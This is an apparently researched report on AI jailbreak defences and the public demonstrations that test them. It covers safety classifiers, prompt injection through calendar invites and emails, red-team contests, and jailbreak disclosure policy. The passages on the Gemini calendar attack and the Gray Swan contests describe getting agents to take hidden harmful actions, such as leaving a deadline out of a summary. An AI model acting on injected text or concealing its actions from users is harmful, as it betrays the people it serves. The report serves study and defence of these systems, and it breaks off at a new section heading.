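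The filters had the widest safety margin in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI used "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose broad blocking over delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so it considered failing to block a harmful request potentially catastrophic.

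In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with much less interference. The classifier still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

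Unlike moving a threshold, retraining of this kind can make a classifier better at separating harmless from harmful requests, so that it blocks fewer harmless ones and also misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't include the rate at which it misses them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

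### Looking back over conversations

A classifier that checks live conversations has to be small and fast, or customers will notice the delay. Software that checks them later can use a larger model and take longer. It can also look for patterns across messages, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written for the release of Claude Opus 4, describes how the company looks for jailbreaks that its live classifiers miss. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

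Monitoring can't take back an answer that a user has already read, so its value depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make the kind of weapon it worries about most, so closing the account after the first few could prevent most of the harm. Closing the account would do little to stop a criminal who needed one piece of malicious code, and the company acknowledges that it offers less protection where a small amount of help is enough. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company has reported stopping real misuse, including research that could have led to biological weapons.

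A company has to keep conversations to review them later. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days, which gives its monitoring time to work but creates a risk for customers with secrets. A law firm or hospital may not want its documents on another company's computers for a month, and a large store of private conversations is worth stealing. Some of the weapons projects that concern Anthropic also last longer than 30 days. Unless the company keeps suspicious conversations for longer, its software could check only part of such a project at any one time.

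Anthropic exempts some customers from its live classifiers if their work requires it. Its staff first check that the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its own systems. An exemption addresses false positives more precisely than a looser threshold, because it helps a vaccine laboratory without relaxing the classifiers for everyone else. But the checks take staff time, and the exemption makes the laboratory's access keys more valuable to thieves, which is one reason Anthropic pays firms to look for stolen keys.

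### Repairing a classifier after an attack

When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it and add them to the classifier's training data. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming, split by date. After training on variations of the older half, the classifier let through 0.53% of the attacks in the newer half, compared with 11% before.

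Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, though getting it into the product could take days. Anthropic expects to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days. Attacks that expose a basic flaw in the design could take weeks or months to fix.

Each repair can also make the classifier block more harmless requests. On a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, the share it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this.

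The fall from 11% to 0.53% shows that a repair can cover attacks similar to those already reported, but not how long the repaired classifier would last, because the people who wrote the newer attacks had never encountered it.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker could therefore expect to find one before long, but would probably lose it soon after. If a project needs help over many weeks, these interruptions would be a serious obstacle. The estimate was a forecast, and it depends on the company hearing about new jailbreaks quickly.

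### Why near-perfect scores can mislead

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic combined 25 harmful biology questions with various known jailbreaks to make 10,000 test examples. Its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Participants in its reward programme and other red teaming still found several methods that worked. As in the prompt injection tests, a good score against known attacks was weak evidence of protection against new ones.

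In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When attackers adapted their methods to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The result is a strong reason to distrust any defence that only its inventors have tested, and only against known attacks. It is weaker evidence about a complete commercial product, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. A company can combine several defences and close the accounts of repeat attackers.

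Combining defences seems to help. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), Luo and Han compared 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best in every case, but that well-chosen combinations were much safer with little loss of usefulness. They tested only single-message attacks, so their results don't show how well the same combinations would resist a user who escalates gradually over several messages.

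Automated attacks have also beaten strong classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for their two-stage design, though only with substantial effort.

Prompt filters may also have a limit that engineering cannot remove. Companies want filters that run significantly faster than the model they guard, since a filter as large as the model would be about as expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

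The proof shows that such models exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Still, a company can't promise in advance that a small external filter will catch everything. The result applies to filters that have no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newest design partly avoids that condition, because its probe uses the main model's own computation. This doesn't make the probe secure, but it is a reason to prefer this kind of classifier.

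### Making attacks expensive

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its classifiers are meant to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". It also aims to keep those that succeed narrow and to notice them before they do much damage.

This is a reasonable standard, and people judge most locks and alarms by it. Beating the classifiers takes work. The person who found the one serious vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' newest design needed 30 hours, and testers sent about 198,000 queries in all. The testers had permission, but a criminal who sent even a small fraction of that number would produce many failed attempts that monitoring software could detect.

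A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, which it normally answered correctly 74% of the time. Under two attacks that disguised the conversation to get past the classifiers, its score fell to 49% and 32%. Someone without expertise would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers might find a disguise that reduces accuracy much less.

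Making jailbreaks harder to find helps least once one becomes public. The person who discovers it may spend 30 hours, but everyone else can copy it in a minute. Discovery may also get easier as AI models get better at writing attacks. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks therefore protects the public only if companies also find and repair them quickly, and only against attackers who lack the resources to keep looking for new ones. A government weapons programme probably has those resources.

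### Holding back new models

A classifier has to meet a higher standard when the model behind it is more capable. In the invented example, a threshold of 50 let through ten harmful requests a day. If each answer from a new model could do ten times as much damage, the same classifier would allow ten times as much harm. The company could set a stricter threshold and block more honest users, improve the classifier, or delay the model's release.

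Anthropic widened the margin with Fable 5 so that it wouldn't have to wait, but by November 2026 it had decided to delay releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November and quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had pushed back some launches.

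Press reports partly confused this pause with another decision in the same essay. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company is instead delaying the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and wants to use that time to improve security and alignment. The pause on general release depends on the classifiers and has no set length.

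Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Delaying products and reassigning staff is expensive, so the company's doubts about its classifiers are more believable than a general statement of concern would be. The decision also puts the good results from January in context, since those came from classifiers protecting a much less capable model against requests about weapons of mass destruction, a subject on which few legitimate requests look dangerous.

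The passage that Johnson quotes doesn't specify an attack success rate or a false positive rate that the classifiers must reach. Without a specified rate, outsiders can't check whether the classifiers have met the standard when Anthropic resumes general release.

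## How are public demonstrations staged?

AI companies publish tests of their own safeguards, but much of what outsiders know comes from people who show an attack working. They may do it for a reporter, on a conference stage, on social media, in a contest or in front of legislators. The setting affects who picks the harmful request, who decides whether the attack worked and how many failures the audience sees.

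### For a reporter

In July 2026, FAR.AI let Will Knight, a reporter for Wired, watch the tests behind its AI Security Leaderboard. The nonprofit had built a tool that generates more than a thousand versions of harmful requests to find ones that work. Knight saw some models write a detailed plan for a cyberattack on an imaginary hydroelectric dam. Success often took dozens of prompts, and the models rejected many of them outright.

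Because the dam was imaginary, FAR.AI could show an alarming answer without producing a plan against a real site, but no engineer could check the plan against the dam's actual equipment. Letting Knight see the refusals made the demonstration more informative, since someone who saw only the final answer might think the model had complied at once. But refusals don't slow this kind of attacker much, because the tool writes the next prompt automatically.

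FAR.AI made nearly all the choices itself, including which models and requests to test and what counted as success. It ran several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found 448 jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, but none for the Claude and GPT models. It published excerpts from some of the jailbreaks and withheld some attacks.

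When FAR.AI's tool finds no jailbreak for a model, that means only that this automated search failed. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that withstood the tool, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote the article, which was published five days after the leaderboard.

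FAR.AI stood to gain influence from the coverage. It released a proposed minimum standard for safeguards alongside the leaderboard, and Gleave told Knight that the findings showed that the industry needed rules imposed from outside. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the report did not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others.

A security firm can also take a finished result to one news outlet. That same month, Mindgard gave Axios an exclusive about a jailbreak that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images and also worked on Grok. Axios reports in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) that it reviewed the prompt, which most readers of such stories can't do. But Mindgard chose the target and ran the tests, and an AI security firm benefits from headlines about insecure AI.

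### On a conference stage

In the summer of 2025, three researchers used text planted in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant turn off the lights, open the shutters over four windows and turn on the boiler in a flat in Tel Aviv. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) explains that the researchers acted as both attacker and victim. They sent the invitation, then asked Gemini to summarise the week's events, as the calendar's owner might.

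Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of Israel's Technion, and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach presented their research at two Las Vegas conferences that August, Black Hat and DEF CON. The DEF CON talk lasted 45 minutes, so the audience learned of the attacks from an explanation and recordings. According to Hackread's *New Promptware Attack Hijacks User's Gemini AI Via Google Calendar Invite*, SafeBreach also released seven videos and a technical account.

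The flat got most of the attention, but only three of the attacks involved household devices. Others sent spam links, deleted appointments or stole details of emails and meetings. Wired counts 14 attacks, while the DEF CON listing, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), has 15. Neither gives the number of failed attempts, so a viewer can't tell how many tries it took to turn off the lights.

The researchers could easily tell whether an attack had worked, because a boiler either comes on or it doesn't. The danger was harder to judge, and they classed 73% of the risks they identified as high or critical using an assessment method they had developed themselves.

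Andy Wen, who manages security for Google's office software, objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a user's calendar. The calendar version might not have reached a user who kept the default. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks also worked through the subject line of an email or the title of a shared document, and Wen's objection doesn't apply to those two routes. Google added several protections in response to the findings, including asking users to confirm more actions and using machine learning to detect suspicious text.

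The researchers had told Google about the flaws in February, six months before the conferences, and Wen said no malicious hackers had used them. That delay allowed the researchers to publish a good deal of technical detail. They had reason to choose vivid examples. According to its description, the talk would overturn the belief that such attacks need rare expertise and expensive hardware, and darkening a flat is more persuasive than deleting an appointment. A successful talk also helps a speaker's career and, in Yair's case, his employer's business. Nassi was already on the Black Hat board for Asia and Europe.

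### On social media

The fastest way to claim a jailbreak is to post it online. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, often does this soon after a new model comes out. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and within hours Pliny claimed to have got past its safeguards. The evidence was screenshots that appeared to show prohibited answers in several high-risk subjects.

Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Grok through prompts alone, but people described the model as "hacked" on its first day. Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* calls that description imprecise because there was no public evidence that anyone had broken into SpaceXAI's servers, taken the model's parameters or accessed another customer's account.

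The person who posts a demonstration chooses the model and the requests, decides what counts as success and selects the evidence. A screenshot can leave out failed attempts and earlier parts of the conversation. Readers also can't easily tell whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct. Others can repeat the test only if the poster publishes the prompt, but then anyone can misuse it until the company responds.

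The claim about Grok 4.5 is nonetheless plausible, because FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok in tests later that month. Other claims are harder to settle. For example, no neutral party judged the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak, which Anthropic dismissed in SecurityWeek.

Many jailbreakers who share their methods online are not trying to prove anything about safety. The Guardian's *Meet the AI Jailbreakers* (2026) describes a group of almost 9,000 on the chat service Discord, run by David McCarthy in California. Some members want adult content, some are annoyed that ChatGPT refused them, and others want to use the models better at work. The methods they share are typically mild. McCarthy told the newspaper that he had never seen one threatening enough to remove, but he accepted that a member might use one to do something awful.

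The same article follows Valen Tagliabue, a professional jailbreaker who privately reports what he finds to the companies. He is well paid for this but told the newspaper that money wasn't his main motive. His work attracts less attention than a first-day announcement because the public usually doesn't see it.

### In open contests

A contest partly solves the problem of one person choosing everything. The organisers set the targets and rules beforehand, many people attack, and someone other than the attacker decides who succeeded.

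The first large public demonstration took place at DEF CON in August 2023. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) calls it the first public event of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it with White House support, and AI companies supplied the models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* counts 2,244 participants and eight models over two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person. The exact number of messages was 164,208, slightly below the figure in the headline.

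The organisers chose the tasks and displayed them on a *Jeopardy!*-style board. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points and bias against a group of people earned 50. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and the prize was a graphics card. The event introduced many people to red teaming, including 220 community college students and others from groups that rarely take part in testing new technology. But 50 minutes is too short for a serious attempt on a well-defended model, and many tasks involved falsehoods or bias that contestants could elicit without getting past a safeguard.

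People from Humane Intelligence, Google and Cohere wrote the report on the results and sent it to their government, corporate and charity partners before publication. They described their analysis as independent. For a later DEF CON contest, the organisers moved away from one-off jailbreaks. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that contestants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that sets out what a model is supposed to do.

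In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge to test whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its new classifiers. The company wrote eight questions about chemical weapons and invited anyone to try to get the model to answer them in detail. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying, an average of about 11 hours each.

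Anthropic also built the automated judge. Claude compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and decided whether the two shared enough detail for the answer to count as harmful. Anthropic found that the judge had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. The company estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the judge had worked properly. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, a fault in the website also let some contestants, including Pliny, pass levels without a jailbreak.

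Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four contestants (one of them a team of two) did in the last two days. Anthropic decided that only the team's method was universal. It classed another as borderline, because that contestant had fed the model parts of an answer, and ruled out the other two. The company began offering prize money on the third day and eventually paid all four winners a total of $55,000. Tagliabue, the first to pass every level, spent much of that year working with Anthropic to test Claude.

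The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same system. In normal use, the company could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

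### Contests with many models

Gray Swan has run larger contests with the UK AI Security Institute that compare models from competing companies. The first took place in March and April 2025 and covered AI agents based on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 invented situations in which contestants tried to make an agent break its rules, for example by revealing a patient's records. Contestants typed some attacks directly to the agent and delivered others through prompt injection. A second contest, late in 2025, covered only prompt injection and tested 13 models in 41 situations (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

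| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Result | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | More than 300,000 chats | Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | More than 62,000 successes | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 successes | $40,000 |

Both Gray Swan contests hid the models' names. In the second, the software gave each contestant a different set of false names and listed the models alphabetically by those names. A contestant with a grudge against one company could not easily single out its model, and no model got extra attacks because it was first on everyone's list.

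The judging was also more independent than in Anthropic's challenge. In the first contest, AI systems made the initial decisions, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the Institute. In the second, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no hint of it in its final message. In one situation, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most cases, software checked the action and an AI judge scored the message.

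Every model in the first contest failed repeatedly, and on every kind of target behaviour. In the second contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an attempt, because contestants could try an attack, look at the response and then choose whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up about 3% of all tries in the second contest but about 13% of the 67,634 submissions.

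The organisers' choices also affected the comparison between models. In the second contest, ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning switched off. In the first, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after contestants had practised on the others, which may have made it look weaker than it was. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

Contestants in the second contest could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly what action the agent had to take, which is much more than a real attacker would know. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply as some real attackers could. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

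After the contest, Gray Swan published its test software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It chose attacks that had failed on every closed model, to limit harm from misuse. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on the open models. Only the UK Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received everything.

The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies whose models were under attack. A contest gives these companies a cheap source of new attacks to train against, and it gives Gray Swan material for the tests that later appear in system cards. Contestants can earn money and sometimes a job. Gray Swan paid 161 people after the first contest and offered the ten best a fast-tracked interview with itself or the Institute. It also gave prizes for finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refused.

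Gray Swan now repeats its prompt injection contest because a single contest soon goes out of date. It had held six rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. The report also describes a new three-week contest against agents as companies sell them, with the surrounding software in place. This should answer a common objection to earlier rounds, that contestants attacked models in simulated settings. In October, Gray Swan announced a challenge with a $300,000 prize pool, which it called the largest yet.

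### For legislators

Some demonstrations are meant to persuade lawmakers. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House of Representatives office building in Washington. Congressional staff and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, tried the exhibits. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the group said it was confident that the event would help motivate Congress to pass legislation.

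Each team chose what to show, and many exhibits had little to do with getting past safeguards. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes two from an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One used a synthetic voice to make convincing, time-wasting phone calls to businesses. The students planned to play recorded calls to businesses that had volunteered and, when feasible, to call another willing business live. The other exhibit was about AI models that hide their real preferences. Both came with policy recommendations, such as compulsory watermarks for synthetic voices.

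Recording a demonstration avoids the risk that it fails live, but it also lets the presenter leave out failed attempts. Using businesses that agreed to take part protects the public, but those businesses may be easier to fool or more patient than others. Neither demonstration came with a count of how often it worked, and no outside judge checked the results.

The organiser's account of the exhibition also became more dramatic. Its first statement listed AI tools that designed new viruses, created fake audio and "misrepresented drone deployments". In a later summary, the Center for AI Policy wrote that visitors had seen how AI can design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones and control humanoid robots. The two lists may refer partly to different exhibits, but misreporting where drones are is very different from taking control of them.

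A House committee organised a closed demonstration on 22 April 2026. Researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, brought laptops and let members of Congress type their own requests into AI models. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the presenters concealed the models' names.

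Letting the audience choose the requests is an improvement, because the presenters can't prepare each answer in advance. But the presenters used models whose ability to refuse had already been disabled, which is possible with open-weight models, so nobody in the room was getting past a safeguard. In an example from their research, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration and an altered one complied. That comparison shows how much difference refusal training makes, not how easily a user could jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude. The committee, the press and NCITE (2026) all used the word "jailbroken", which doesn't distinguish a model altered in this way from one whose safeguards a user has got past.

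NCITE also had something to gain, since it is funded by the Department of Homeland Security, which the committee that hosted NCITE oversees. One NCITE researcher described the trip as the most impactful experience in 20 years of work.

Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, built an app that got two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. According to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, but did not release the app to the public. One group of congressional staff was shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented such responses.

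The models were already old when the TIME reporter saw the app in late 2025, and newer ones resisted jailbreaks better. The reporter couldn't tell whether the instructions would work. CivAI said independent biologists had found them "by and large correct", while Google said it couldn't verify research it hadn't been able to review. Withholding the app was sensible given the subject, but it meant the public couldn't check either account.

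### Whom to tell first

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker first, then wait an agreed period, often a few months, before publishing so that the company can fix the flaw. The calendar researchers followed this custom, and Google already had a process for handling flaws that expose data.

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

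Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a programme that pays for individual reports unsuitable for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google instead asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could flag a bad answer but not explain the method behind it. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track what happened to their reports.

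Google has a point, since no one can remove the weaknesses behind most jailbreaks by editing a line of code. But a company can benefit from a report without fixing the underlying weakness, as Anthropic showed when it quickly retrained its classifier. Some flaws may take months to fix, and the company can't start until it knows about them.

Established organisations get a better response from AI companies than individuals do, though not always a good one. Gleave told The Guardian that FAR.AI had sent the companies dozens of detailed reports over about two years. The companies usually worked hard to fix a problem if the fix was simple and didn't seriously damage the product. FAR.AI also has personal contacts at the companies, which most hobbyists lack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that testing a model for harmful answers breaks most companies' rules, and that researchers who report such answers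 may not be sure they are legally protected.

### What non-disclosure agreements forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing any jailbreak without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover prompts, answers, findings and communications.

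Some secrecy is necessary because a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could do great harm if it appeared online before the company repaired it. But these confidentiality agreements have no end date, so participants can't describe the flaw even in general terms after the repair, when secrecy protects the company's reputation more than the public. It's also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. The company that receives the report decides how serious the flaw is, usually by criteria that participants can't see.

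Having to sign such an agreement gives skilled people a reason to stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a reader of the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology programme but thought that signing was "a lot to ask". A person who won't sign can stay silent, sell the jailbreak or, as many jailbreakers do, post it online.

Anthropic started a more open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model in June 2026. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies about it. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover weapons of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk does. A more charitable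 explanation is that published details of a biological weapons jailbreak could do more lasting damage, but that would justify a longer delay rather than permanent silence.

### The case for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to start by narrowing these agreements. Researchers would keep exact prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could alert governments and other affected companies at any time. Companies would also publish their criteria for severity and accept reports year-round.

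One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common standard and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to respond before the researcher could publish. The companies would also fund rewards for researchers, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how long they took to fix.

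The precedent for a body that coordinates the disclosure of jailbreaks is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Software companies cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely once the centre knows about it. The case for such a body is strongest when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, as Mindgard's did, because no single company has much reason to warn its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has, however, arranged for its members to share such information.

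A software flaw usually disappears when users install the update, but a slightly altered jailbreak may still work after a repair. Publishing a jailbreak after a few months could also help someone attack downloaded copies of open-weight models. The clearing house would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks and need to guard it well.

The authors have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored and Gleave's organisation tests models for many of the companies before release. Still, their proposal would have someone other than the attacker or the company judge severity, and most of the demonstrations had no such judge.

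In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a first version of part of this system. The tool is free and its code is public. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT centre's existing process, so a researcher no longer needs a contact inside the right company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

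## What can a demonstration prove, and how is its seriousness measured?

A genuine demonstration proves that someone got past a system's safeguards at least once. It doesn't show how often the method works or whether the system's answer would help anyone do harm. Testers try to find out more by measuring how much a jailbreak costs to find, how long experts take to find one, how much of the model's ability remains when it's used, and how much it helps an attacker.

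### What follows from one success

Suppose a researcher posts a screenshot in which a chatbot explains how to break into a company's network. If the screenshot is genuine, it refutes any claim that the chatbot never gives such answers, which can be important in itself. Lobbyists had told the congressional staff who saw CivAI's app that safeguards prevented such responses, and one real counterexample was enough to disprove this.

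The screenshot doesn't show how many times the researcher tried. An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, and about a 95% chance in 300. The average number of successes in 100 tries is one, but some sets of 100 contain two or three and others contain none.

A screenshot of one success could come from an attack that works half the time or from one that rarely works. To tell which, readers need to know the number of tries, and even then one success is weak evidence about the rate. After one success in 100 tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A run of failures also leaves the rate uncertain. An attack that works 3% of the time will fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 such runs. By the statistical "rule of three", if *n* tries all fail, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*.

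Real attempts may not be independent. For example, one wording in 100 might always work while the other 99 never do. Repeating a failed wording would then be useless, but anyone who learned the successful one could use it every time. A demonstrator can tell whether a success came from the wording or from chance by running the same prompt repeatedly in new conversations.

The demonstrator should also make the request without a jailbreak, in case the model would have answered anyway. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, gives results for 360 harmful requests, each put to four leading models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Someone who used a jailbreak to get Grok to answer one of those 15 requests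 might have got the same answer by asking a few times without it.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

Large tests produce more answers than people can read, so testers use AI models as judges. FAR.AI's judge scored each answer on how fully it complied, how closely it kept to the request, and how many of the harmful details on a prepared list it contained. An answer was flagged only if it passed on all three. FAR.AI's staff then labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 89% of these, but the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

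When real successes are rare, even a 2.3% false alarm rate can make most reported successes false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. The judge would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 990, so about three-quarters of the reported successes would be false. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak largely avoids this problem, because a few false alarms could not raise an attack's success rate to the required 75%.

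The missed answers have the opposite effect. If the judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers for every kind of attack, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third, the same jailbreak would score 67% and fail to qualify. The miss rate must vary somewhat between attacks, since ten jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3 did qualify in biology. Still, the judge's errors make FAR.AI's failure to find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

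Judges also disagree. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five AI models from different companies judge the same 6,840 answers from attacks on three Claude models. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 20.0% of them harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%, so the choice of judge alone could more than triple the number of successes a tester reports.

Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges agreed. The panel confirmed only 16% of the successes a single scorer had flagged for one kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.8, but 94% for another kind on Claude Fable 5.1. Readers therefore can't correct other people's results by subtracting a fixed percentage for overcounting.

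Even a unanimous panel may be wrong about whether an answer would work. The people who labelled FAR.AI's 600 answers were experts in jailbreaking, not in chemistry or explosives. They checked whether each answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but no specialist assessed it. A model can invent a precise recipe that fails, or give a correct one that is already in a textbook. Some researchers, including those at the UK AI Security Institute, test usefulness more directly by studying how much an AI system helps people carry out a task, but such studies need volunteers and take much more work than grading text.

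### What it costs to find a jailbreak

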